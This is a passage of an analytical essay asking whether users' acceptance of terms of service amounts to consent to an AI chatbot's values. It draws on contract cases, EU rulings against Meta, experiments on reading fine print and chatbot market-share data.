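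Pennsylvania's Superior Court has instead required better notice when people give up something important. In *Chilutti v. Uber*, it required companies to state on the sign-up screen that customers were giving up the right to a jury trial. Uber's lawyer told the state's Supreme Court that anyone could read the terms and that not reading them was "your prerogative", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2026, only on procedural grounds. Montgomery McCracken's *The Chilutti Test Returns* reports that the Superior Court has since adopted the test again.

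Under this test, even a ticked box may not be enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pennsylvania Courts Raise the Bar for Clickwrap Arbitration Clauses* (2026) describes a man who bought a season pass to an amusement park and ticked a box accepting the terms. The text beside the box did not mention arbitration, which appeared on pages seven and eight of a linked document. If courts applied the same standard to the values built into an AI, a company would have to describe its most important choices about those values on the sign-up screen.

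The European Union goes further by regulating what the terms contain. Under its 1993 directive on unfair terms, a clause that a consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at her expense. An unfair clause does not bind her, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include clauses that let a seller change a product or service without a valid reason.

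That example could apply to an AI company's right to modify its model. The company might have a valid reason, such as fixing a dangerous answer, but it could not rely on the clause alone to justify whatever changes it liked. The directive helps less if someone dislikes the chatbot's values from the start, because courts generally cannot use it to review a contract's main subject if the company has described that subject in plain language. European data protection and competition rulings set separate limits on consent.

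### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over his death at 16. In a filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT in ways that violated its terms and had deliberately bypassed its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and, in a statement in Carrier Management, accused OpenAI of blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

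OpenAI's argument may not depend on a binding contract. In a product liability case, a manufacturer can sometimes reduce or avoid liability by showing that someone misused the product, and OpenAI could use its terms as evidence of what it had told users not to do. But a user's promise to follow the rules doesn't settle whether the company trained its model responsibly, just as a warning on a ladder doesn't settle whether the ladder was badly made.

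No court had ruled on the argument by early 2026. According to a defence lawyers' article on Mondaq, the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Raine a legal duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it had caused his death. California's courts were considering whether to coordinate the case with similar lawsuits and had scheduled a hearing for 30 January.

### Doe v. OpenAI Foundation

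Raine's age raises another difficulty for any company that relies on its terms. In California, a contract made by a minor is usually voidable, which means it stands unless the minor cancels it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. A few kinds of contract are void and never bind the minor.

A parent in Hawaii filed *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* in a federal court in California on 13 October 2026, on behalf of a 12-year-old daughter and a 16-year-old son who use ChatGPT. El Cronista reports that the plaintiffs consider OpenAI's terms void for everyone who accepted them as a minor. They want to represent all such people in the United States who have used ChatGPT since November 2022, including those who are now adults. They accuse OpenAI of training its models on children's data without parental consent and want it to give each person company shares, or their cash value,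 based on how much text that person contributed.

OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. According to the complaint, the company never checks for this permission, and ChatGPT kept answering the girl after she gave her age as 12. OpenAI had not commented publicly on these allegations when El Cronista reported them. If they are true, OpenAI set a condition for valid agreement but accepted users without checking whether they met it.

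The plaintiffs still face several obstacles. If the terms are only voidable, people who signed up as children and are now well into adulthood may have waited too long to cancel. OpenAI could also ask for arbitration. In an earlier California case, a girl's lawyers cancelled "all contracts" with a company on her behalf, but Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) reports that the judge sent her claims to arbitration anyway. The terms in that case left disputes about the arbitration clause's validity to the arbitrator. Even if OpenAI's terms are void, the company would not necessarily owe its former users shares.

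The lawsuit is about data, but the argument about age would apply equally to values. A company that counted every account as an endorsement of its model's values would be counting many children, who can often legally take back their agreement.

### What a finding of assent proves

If a court finds that Ana accepted her chatbot company's terms, the company can enforce a clause against her, such as the one on arbitration, unless the clause is unconscionable or otherwise invalid. The judges in the Uber and Yahoo cases decided where a dispute should be heard. Nobody asked them whether customers had given either company a right to run its service as it saw fit, and their rulings don't imply that customers had.

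The reasons for the objective theory also don't extend that far. Courts hold people to the appearance of agreement because others rely on it, as the builder does when he buys the tiles. An AI company may rely on Ana's click when it plans for lawsuits, but not when it decides how the chatbot should handle stories about young thieves. It would have trained the model the same way if she had never signed up.

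A company could try to close the gap by adding a clause in which users agree that the company may choose and change the model's values. If the notice were clear enough, a court might enforce the clause, and Ana would probably lose a claim that a later change had broken her contract. The clause would not bind Carla, and people who have accepted no terms bring different kinds of lawsuit. A company with much worse values could use the same clause and, within the limits on unfair terms, enforce it just as easily.

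## Rulings on consent given to a dominant company

When an American court decides whether Ana agreed to a company's terms, it looks mainly at what the screen showed her and what she clicked. European regulators also ask what would have happened if she had refused. They have asked this mostly in disputes with Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The disputes concern personal data and, more recently, access for rival AI assistants. They test whether people can freely consent to a company's request when they can hardly avoid the company, though none of them concerns a model's values.

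### What the GDPR requires

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets out six legal grounds for using personal data, and consent is one of them. As IDPC's *Conditions for Valid Consent*, a guide from Malta's data protection authority, explains, consent must be:

- **freely given**, so the person has a real choice;
- **specific**, so it covers stated purposes and not whatever the company thinks of later;
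- **informed**, so she knows at least who will use her data and why; and
- **unambiguous**, so she shows it by a clear statement or action.

The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent. If it asks for consent inside a longer document, it must clearly separate the request from everything else and use plain language. Uber's link to its terms was enough to bind Spencer Meyer to an arbitration clause, but a company could not get valid consent to data use by putting the request on the ninth page of a linked contract.

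Under Recital 42 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory statements placed before the regulation's articles, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7*). This is stricter than Simmons's test, which disregards minor losses such as missing a lift to the station. Even a small penalty for refusing might count against the company under the GDPR.

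Under Recital 43, consent should not justify the use of data where there is a clear imbalance of power between the two sides. The recital's main example is a public authority. According to activeMind.legal's *Recital 43*, the law also presumes that consent is not free when a company asks for a single consent to several uses of data that it could reasonably have separated, or when it makes a service depend on consent that the service does not need. For example, a torch app does not need its user's address book, so it should work even if she doesn't share it.

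### The Facebook case

To use Facebook, people had to let it track them on other websites and apps, link the data to their accounts and use it to sell targeted advertising. In February 2019, the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from imposing these terms on private users in Germany without their separate consent, as activeMind.legal recounts. The authority considered Facebook dominant among social networks in Germany and treated its breach of data protection law as an abuse of that position. Facebook appealed, and a German court sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which answered them in July 2023.

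The Court also considered whether Meta could use data without consent on the ground that it needed the data to carry out its contract with users. It held that the use must be "objectively indispensable" to the main purpose of the contract, and that mentioning the use in the contract makes no difference. Personalised content may be useful, but the Court thought Meta could probably provide a social network without it, and left the German court to check this.

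A company's dominance doesn't automatically make its users' consent invalid. But the Court's press release, which IEU Monitoring carries, calls dominance "an important factor" because it can limit users' freedom of choice. The company has to prove that users consented freely. IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* explains that users must be able to keep using the service while refusing particular uses of their data that it doesn't need. They should also have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary, for an appropriate fee", according to Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundeskartellamt*.

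The argument that agreeing to the terms is enough begins with the claim that nobody is entitled to a product on different terms. But the Court thinks users of a dominant network are sometimes entitled to different terms for their data. Simmons had the same worry when he denied that a board member consents by staying silent if she can object only by resigning.

The Court was also reluctant to infer much from what people do online. EU law gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as information about health or politics, unless the person has plainly made it public. Visiting a website about depression does not make a person's interest in it public. Pressing a "Like" button there does so only if she had knowingly chosen settings that let anyone see it. The exception also covers only what people reveal about themselves, so it does not apply when someone else discloses a person's illness.

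### Consent or pay

In *Meta's peculiar acumen*, Kuenzler interprets the judgment's phrase about an appropriate fee as allowing dominant social networks to offer a paid version to people who refuse to let the networks use their data. Soon after the judgment, in November 2023, Meta began offering Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a monthly subscription without advertisements. Users could still use the services for free if they let Meta combine their personal data to target advertisements.

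Three national regulators asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, whether this produced valid consent. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) considered large online platforms in general and concluded that "in most cases" they cannot get valid consent by offering only these two choices (quoted in Ginn, *EDPB Adopts Opinion on the Validity of the “Consent or Pay” Model*). The opinion identifies two particular dangers. A platform may fail to offer a free version without behavioural advertising (advertising based on tracking what people do), or it may charge so much that people cannot choose freely.

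CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected that this would create "a two-speed data protection regime", with different rules for large platforms. The worry is reasonable because size alone does not show that people lack alternatives. But a rule about free choice has to take some account of what people lose by refusing. A reader who dislikes a cooking website's terms can find another recipe in a minute, whereas someone who leaves Facebook may lose touch with a group of friends.

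Meanwhile, the European Commission was investigating Meta under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. In July 2024 it reached the preliminary view that Meta had failed to offer a "less personalised but equivalent version" of its networks (quoted in The Current). Meta added a free option with less personalised advertisements that November, but in April 2025 the Commission still fined it €200 million for the arrangement it offered before that change. The Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) states that Meta had not given consumers the choice of a service that uses less of their personal data.

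BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, objected that Meta showed the new option late in the sequence of screens, described it in language that was neither clear nor neutral, and gave users the impression that they could ignore the later steps. A company can use design choices like these to ensure that few people take an alternative it technically offers.

In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) announced that Meta would give users an "effective choice" between full and more limited personalisation. Meta introduced the choice in January 2026. Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026) reports that people who choose the limited version still pay nothing, and see advertisements based on what they look at during that session and on basic details such as age, location and gender. Meta estimates that the limited version uses 90% less data. In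 July 2026, Meta was still appealing against the fine.

Neither Meta nor the Commission has published how many people chose the new version. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's advertising revenue grew by 18% in Europe, compared with 33% in the United States and Canada, and an analyst quoted by Infobae thought the new option was partly responsible for the slower growth in Europe. If so, quite a few people refused full tracking once refusing was free, and their earlier acceptance was poor evidence of what they wanted. But exchange rates or a weaker economy could also have slowed growth, so the figures cannot show how many people changed their minds.

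### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Suppose Ana's family arranges everything on WhatsApp, and Meta adds its assistant, Meta AI, to the app. Ana did not join WhatsApp to get an assistant, and she can't easily persuade twenty relatives to move to another app. She can ignore Meta AI, so nobody has forced its values on her. But if she tries it, she may be doing so only because it is already in an app she uses.

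Italy's competition authority opened a case against Meta in July 2025. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*, the case began after Meta placed Meta AI inside WhatsApp more prominently than competing services. The dispute widened in October 2025, when Meta changed its terms for businesses to exclude other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp. The authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during the investigation.

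The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and extended it to Italy in April 2026. The extension took away the Italian authority's power to apply EU competition law to the same conduct, so the authority closed its case in June 2026. Teleborsa's *AGCM chiude istruttoria su Meta AI* (2026) stresses that the authority had not cleared Meta. The authority never ruled on whether Meta had broken the law by giving its assistant such a prominent place.

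Meta let competitors back into WhatsApp in March 2026, but charged a fee that the Commission thought would exclude them as effectively as the ban had. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta said it would appeal. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains the Commission's provisional reasoning. The Commission considers WhatsApp dominant because so many people use it that they find it hard to switch, which makes the app an important way for AI companies to reach them. Meta's earlier decision to open WhatsApp to other assistants also matters, because the law is stricter about withdrawing access than about never granting it.

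Meta has disputed both the need for the order and its fairness. AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that people can get AI from "app stores, operating systems, devices, websites, and industry partnerships". Chan's (2026) *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* reports that, after the June decision, Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The Commission has since published its full decision, which rejected Meta's arguments that competitors did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fees had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

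The investigation continues, so these findings are not final. The order also mainly protects competitors, and protects Ana only indirectly. However, *La Commissione Europea ordina a Meta di ripristinare l'accesso a WhatsApp* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, described the order as preserving Europeans' freedom to choose their assistant on WhatsApp. If Ana can choose between several assistants there and picks Meta's, her choice is slightly better evidence that she accepts how it behaves, though choosing still gives her no say in how any of them behaves.

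### From data to values

The GDPR does not regulate a model's priorities as such. A chatbot that refuses to write the shoplifting story may use no more of Ana's data than one that writes it. But some of the reasoning in the Facebook case also applies to values. Facebook attached tracking that users did not need to a service they could hardly leave, so accepting the whole package did not show that they accepted the tracking. Similarly, if Ana could book a doctor's appointment only through one company's chatbot, her click would show that she wanted to see a doctor, not that she accepted the chatbot's values.

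The analogy is weaker in one important respect, because a chatbot can't run without priorities, whereas Facebook can run without tracking people across the internet. Whether a chatbot writes the requested shoplifting story, refuses or adds a moral, it puts some considerations ahead of others. An AI company could therefore argue that values are part of its product in a way that tracking was never part of a social network.

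That argument shows that a chatbot needs some values, but not that it needs the particular ones the company chose. The Court asked whether the contract could work without the specific use of data in question. A story-writing chatbot can work well without putting morals at the end of its stories, so by the same test the company could not call the morals indispensable.

Refusing to help with a bomb is not essential to the service either, but the company does not need Ana's consent for it. The GDPR similarly lets companies use data without consent for other reasons, such as protecting someone's life, but those reasons have their own tests. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests", for instance, must show that no less intrusive method would be as effective. If an AI company defended its policy on stories as a way of protecting children, it would have to explain why a setting available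 only to adults would not work as well.

### An equivalent alternative to a model's priorities

For values, the closest thing to an equivalent alternative is the same model at the same price, with a choice over the disputed defaults. OpenAI already lets users change some of its defaults. To meet the Court's standard, a company would have to let Ana decide on each default separately, so that she could turn off the morals in her stories without changing how the chatbot discusses immigration. It would also have to show her the choice clearly, not in the way BEUC criticised.

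An older or weaker model would not be equivalent. If only last year's model would write the story, Ana might accept the new model's refusals because the new model was better at everything else. A fee would also be hard to justify. Facebook's subscription replaced advertising revenue, but an AI company loses very little when a user changes a default. It might reasonably charge if it had to train a separate model, although wealthier users would then have more choice about values.

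The WhatsApp order suggests another kind of alternative, in which users stay on the service they depend on but choose another company's assistant. This would help people who cannot leave the service but are not attached to its assistant. Each assistant would still come with a complete set of values, so someone who liked how Meta AI discussed politics but not how it wrote stories would have to accept both or neither.

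None of this would help Carla. If the letting agent could choose how strictly the chatbot judged gaps in employment, his consent to that setting might be free, specific and informed, but it would not count as Carla's consent.

AI companies can reply, as Meta did, that people already have plenty of assistants to choose from. Whether that is true depends on the market and on how much people lose by switching. If it is true, a company has much less reason to offer an alternative itself, because the Court made its demands of a company that users could not easily replace.

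Companies could also object to the cost of making sure that no combination of settings is dangerous. Ten settings with two positions each would produce 1,024 versions of a chatbot. Two harmless settings might combine badly, for example if one made the chatbot more frank about drugs and another made it less likely to question what users told it. This is a good reason to keep the number of settings small and to leave the most serious refusals out of them, but it does not explain why a company could not offer a setting for morals in stories.

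## Experiments on what people read and think they agreed to

If an AI company offered Ana a setting for morals in stories, she would consent to the result only if she understood the choice. For almost twenty years, researchers have studied how much attention people pay to online terms, mostly using social networks, software licences and privacy policies. None of the experiments described here involved chatbots, but the participants clicked much the same buttons as Ana.

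### A first-born child and a kidney

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. Of these students, 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. All of them then had to look at the terms of service, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on a text that would take about 16 minutes to read. One clause required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Another let NameDrop share their data with their employers and the US National Security Agency. In all, 93% of the students accepted the terms, and by the researchers' count 98% missed these clauses.

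In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), the same researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, recruited through a paid survey panel. This time the terms required users to give NameDrop a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery themselves. Half the participants spent 32 seconds or less on the terms, and 83% accepted them.

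The reading times are more reliable evidence than the count of people who missed the kidney clause, because nobody can read 4,700 words in half a minute. When the researchers asked participants to describe any concerns, only four mentioned the clause. But 37 people had kept the terms open for at least five minutes, so a few of them may have seen the clause and taken it for a joke, or not bothered to write about it. The researchers had also told participants that they were evaluating a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, which gave them less reason to be careful.

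People also misreport how much they read. Among the older adults who gave a clear answer, 39% said they often join services without reading the terms, although 78% of all participants had just accepted NameDrop's privacy policy without opening it. On average, they claimed to spend more than 16 minutes reading Facebook's privacy policy when signing up. Surveys therefore probably overstate how much people read. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies, and another 22% said they sometimes do. An AI company that asked its users whether they had read its terms should expect similar exaggeration.

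### Shoppers who never open the licence

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, also studied people shopping with their own money. They used browsing records from January 2007 for households that had agreed to let a research company log every web page they visited. They examined visits to 66 software companies and counted a licence as opened if it stayed on the screen for at least one second. Of 3,534 people who began to pay for a program, six had opened the licence. Visitors to software shops who opened a licence spent a median of 29 seconds on it, while an average licence would have taken 8 to 10 minutes to read. In a later version covering 90 companies, Bakos and colleagues again found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence.

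Unlike Ana, these shoppers could buy a program without being asked to accept anything, because the researchers left out companies that made customers click "I agree" during checkout. NameDrop users, who had to choose between signing up and reading the policy, opened it far more often, though more than three quarters of them still didn't.

Bakos and colleagues wanted to test Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde's 1979 argument that a minority of careful customers can protect those who don't read the terms. If enough careful customers refuse to buy when the terms are bad, and the seller cannot tell them apart from other customers, the seller has to offer everyone good terms. An AI company could use the same argument to reassure Ana that she need not study its policies if thousands of more careful users do.

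The argument depends on how many careful customers there are. Bakos and colleagues estimate that customer support, one of the more valuable terms in a software licence, costs about 20% of a program's price. A company that sells 1,000 copies at £100 each could save £20,000 by dropping support. If one or two customers read the licence and went elsewhere, it would lose at most £200 in sales. About 200 customers would have to leave before the lost sales exceeded the savings.

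To see whether shoppers had instead learned about the licences from other people, the researchers checked visits to 25 websites that review products or report on technology. Only three shoppers had looked at anything about licences there. The researchers accept that sellers may still offer decent terms to protect their reputations.

Reputation may do more to restrain an AI company, because users can complain publicly about the values they see in a chatbot's answers. But they can't see all of its values. McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* distinguishes qualities that customers can check before buying, qualities they discover through use, and qualities they can't judge even after use. If the chatbot puts morals in its stories, Ana will probably notice within a week. If it leans slightly to one side on immigration, or marks tenants down for gaps in employment, she may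 never notice, because she sees only her own conversations.

### Why people do not read

McDonald and Cranor calculated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited in a year. They took the 75 most popular websites, found a median policy length of about 2,500 words, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which gives 10 minutes per policy. They estimated from 2008 data that the average internet user visited 1,462 different websites a year. Reading all the policies would therefore take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. Their low and high estimates were 181 and 304 hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but 1,462 policies at 10 minutes each come to 244.)

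The total is rough because it relies on a yearly number of websites estimated from weekly and monthly figures. It also assumes that people would read the policy of every website they glanced at. Ana could instead read just the contracts of services she uses every day. Her chatbot's terms might take 20 minutes to read, and she could spare that time once.

But reading the contract for 20 minutes would gain her very little, because she can't negotiate any of the clauses and the contract leaves out the model's values. A company that claims users consented to those values therefore has an even bigger problem than the low reading rates suggest.

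### Whether clearer notices help

A company could respond by writing a shorter and clearer notice. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether this makes a difference. They created a fake online survey, supposedly for research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, and asked people about risky sexual behaviour. Each person saw one of six versions of a privacy notice, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. The policy stayed the same, but the researchers varied its presentation, using recommended techniques such as clear titles, concrete examples and an easy-to-read font.

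The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the study's conclusion that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior". This is striking because the questions were intimate and people had good reason to care who would see their answers. Some may have trusted medical researchers to keep the answers private whatever the notice said, which would explain why they answered as freely as before but would not show that they had understood the notice.

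Making a contract easier to find does not seem to help much either. Marotta-Wurgler (2012) tested this in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* using the browsing records of software shoppers. Displaying a licence prominently made almost no difference to how many people read it, and the few who did were about as likely to buy whether or not the terms were one-sided.

Even people who read a policy carefully can misunderstand it. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, 749 internet users received policies in one of three formats: ordinary prose, a short summary linked to a full policy, or a standardised list. Participants could not reliably work out from any of the formats what the companies did with data.

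Other research is more encouraging. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review of earlier studies for the British government, lists techniques that look promising, including summary tables, icons, explanations that appear when a term becomes relevant, and telling people how long a document takes to read. A technical report for the same project cites a 2016 study by Elshout and colleagues as evidence that better presentation can improve understanding.

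An experiment by Steinfeld, described by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, suggests that a privacy policy's length and placement affect how much of it people read. When people had only a link to the policy, almost 80% ticked the box without opening it. People who were shown the 451-word policy itself spent nearly a minute on it. Most people can't read every word in that time, but they can read a much larger share of the text than anyone at NameDrop did in the same time.

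These results can be reconciled because Ben-Shahar and Chilton changed how a notice was written, whereas Steinfeld compared a notice that people had to open with one already on the screen. An AI company that wanted users to understand its values would probably do best to show them a few examples, such as a request for the shoplifting story and its chatbot's answer, which Ana could understand in ten seconds. But the company would choose the examples, and it could easily leave out answers that users would dislike.

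Ordinary terms are much less clear than this. Kang and McCosker analysed the terms of 13 social media platforms, collected between May and December 2025, and found difficult language and many non-committal phrases. They did not test whether users understood the terms.

### Which kinds of consent survive

Ana may be sensible not to read the terms, but that doesn't mean she knows what they contain. The evidence therefore refutes any claim that most users give informed consent to particular clauses. The same would apply to a chatbot's values if a company put them in the contract and relied on a click as consent.

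The experiments also weaken the presumption, modelled on Davis's reading of Locke, that people who keep using a service after a notice have agreed to the change. But the experiments tested long documents, and people may well read a two-line email about children in stories. A company that sends such an email could check whether users read it by asking a sample of them a week later what had changed.

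The doctrine of blanket assent never required customers to read routine clauses, so it still applies when they don't. The 417 people who accepted the kidney clause had not agreed to surgery, but blanket assent doesn't cover a clause that outrageous. Their clicks are therefore little evidence of whether they had agreed to routine clauses, such as NameDrop's rules against spam.

People can also consent to let someone else decide, as newspaper subscribers do with the editor, and Ana could accept the chatbot's values in the same way. But she would have to know that the company chose those values and that its choice could affect her answers. If she thinks the chatbot only reports what is on the internet, she doesn't know there is a decision to leave to the company. Reading times don't show whether she thinks that.

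A better test for AI would leave out the contract and ask users how they expect their chatbot to behave. Researchers could show them 20 requests, including some on which companies disagree, and ask whether the chatbot would answer, refuse or add a warning. Users who predicted most of the responses correctly would have a reasonable idea of what they were accepting, even if they had never opened the terms. Those who could not would have agreed to something much vaguer. Laziness might not be the reason, since even AI models given the whole Model Spec often disagreed about which responses complied with it. Users who predicted every response correctly would have met only the knowledge condition of valid consent, and might still have had no real alternative.

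### What people believe binds them

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers presented people with more than two dozen scenarios, covering sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts, in which someone agrees to something because of a lie. Most non-lawyers judged that the deceived person had consented, although most philosophical theories of consent imply the opposite.

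Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers studied a case closer to terms of service in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020). In their scenarios, a seller lies about a product, the written contract contradicts the lie, and the customer signs without reading. Across four studies, people without legal training tended to think the customer had consented and that a court would enforce the contract as written. People with legal training were much more sceptical. The fine print also made people less inclined to sue, complain or warn others.

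The participants judged stories about imaginary customers, and they might be less forgiving if they had lost the money themselves. But the pattern fits the view of a speaker quoted by the University of Chicago Law School, who said that lawyers concentrate on the wording of privacy policies, whereas other people also rely on experience and existing beliefs. These people may assume that a company can legally do something invasive even if the policy makes them uncomfortable.

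These beliefs help an AI company in one respect. People who think a signature binds them to the fine print seem to hold the belief Raz requires for consent, so they are doing more than clicking through to get a recipe. But if they assume the company could have done as it liked anyway, they are closer to Hume's subjects, who saw nothing to consent to.

Neither belief makes the consent valid. If a company disclosed on page nine of its terms that its supposedly neutral chatbot favoured one party, many users might conclude that they had agreed to it. Their opinion would be evidence that they saw the practice as legitimate, but the company would still have misled them. A lack of complaints would not show valid consent either, because people who think they signed away their right to object may not complain.

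## Market evidence on alternatives and the cost of leaving

A user could know exactly how her chatbot behaves and still have no real alternative to it. Whether she accepts it voluntarily depends partly on what makes a choice voluntary, and philosophers disagree about that.

Nozick thinks that having few options does not make a choice involuntary, as long as the people who limited those options acted within their rights. He imagines 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who agree about how attractive everyone is. The most attractive man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thinks they still marry voluntarily, because everyone before them had a right to choose. He takes the same view of a worker who must take an unpleasant job or starve.

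Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. In one of her examples, a woman lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave but would die on the way, so she does not stay voluntarily, even if nobody has violated her rights. In another, a woman lives in a city that has everything she could want but is surrounded by an electric fence. She stays voluntarily, even though she could not get out, because she stays for the reason that she is happy there.

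Nozick's standard is easier for an AI company to meet, but we can't use it to show that users gave the company its right to choose a chatbot's values. We would have to know that the company was acting within its rights before we could call users' acceptance voluntary, so that acceptance can't be the source of those rights. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that the standard also has the odd result that a justly convicted prisoner is not forced to stay in prison.

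Olsaretti's standard avoids these problems, but somebody has to decide which alternatives are acceptable. She thinks acceptability depends on a person's well-being and not simply on their tastes, so Ana is not forced to use one chatbot just because she finds the others dull.

Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways people can lack a reasonable alternative to an automated system: there is only one provider, every provider uses such a system, or the providers that don't are out of practical reach. Chatbot users could face versions of all three.

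### How many chatbots people use

Ana can choose from at least half a dozen well-known chatbots, but ChatGPT gets most of the traffic. It received 56.4% of visits to chatbot websites in September 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). That estimate, from the analytics company Similarweb, leaves out mobile apps. The marketing agency Graphite used Similarweb's data but included apps, and put ChatGPT's share at 81.4%, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) instead gives the share of American adults who said in February that they ever use each chatbot.

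| Chatbot | Website visits, worldwide, September 2026 (Infobae) | Website and app visits, worldwide, July to September 2026 (*ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*) | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% | 44% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5% | 24% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% | – |
| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% | 8% |
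| Copilot | 1.5% | – | 17% |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% | – |
| Meta AI | – | – | 14% |

The first two columns differ so much that ChatGPT's lead must be far larger in apps than in browsers. Website visits also understate use of Microsoft's Copilot, which people can use inside Windows and Office without opening a website.

None of these figures shows that people are stuck with ChatGPT, since customers can be free to leave even a dominant product. The Pew survey suggests that many chatbot users have tried alternatives. Its percentages, including 3% for Character.ai, add up to 116% of adults, although only 49% use any chatbot, so the average user has tried more than two. A few people who use every chatbot could raise that average, but however the use is divided, at least 19% of adults, or nearly two in five chatbot users, must use more than one. Some of them may have opened the second chatbot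 only once, but they know how to find an alternative.

People can also avoid depending on any company's future decisions by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. Someone who keeps a copy of one of DeepSeek's open-weight models can go on using it after DeepSeek changes its own chatbot, and with enough skill can retrain it to behave differently. The largest models need expensive computers, so most people would use an open-weight model through another company's service, and that company would decide when to replace it.

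Falling prices help too, because they make it cheaper for new companies to compete. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Developers pay these prices, so they matter less to Ana, who can already use several chatbots for free.

### Assistants that someone else chose

Ben's employer has picked one chatbot, so he has a single provider for as long as he keeps his job, however many others there are.

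It is hard to tell how many people are in his position. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports from the Pew survey that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but that includes people who do so by choice. Some employers are explicit about requiring AI use. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told his staff that he expected all of them to use AI and that their performance reviews would cover it. Employees given such an instruction still have some freedom if they can choose the tool.

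Universities also make these choices for large numbers of people. In 2025, California State University arranged to give more than 460,000 students access to a version of ChatGPT. Students can decline to use it unless a lecturer sets an assignment that requires it.

Ben could look for another job. Under Nozick's standard, his acceptance is voluntary even if he couldn't find one, because employers have a right to choose their staff's software. Under Olsaretti's, it depends on what would happen to him if he left. A nurse who could start at another hospital on Monday has an acceptable alternative, but a man of 60 in a town with one large employer probably doesn't. If every employer in Ben's trade adopted a chatbot, he would also face Stone and Mittelstadt's second problem.

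Many people use an AI model without choosing an assistant. Someone who searches Google about a rash on her arm and reads the AI Overview, an answer that a model writes above the ordinary results, has not chosen Gemini over Claude. Graphite found that AI Overviews appear in 62% of American searches, and according to Digital Applied's *Pew 2026* (2026), 60% of American adults read AI-generated search summaries. The pressure is mild, like that of Meta AI in WhatsApp, because people can scroll past the summary or use another search engine.

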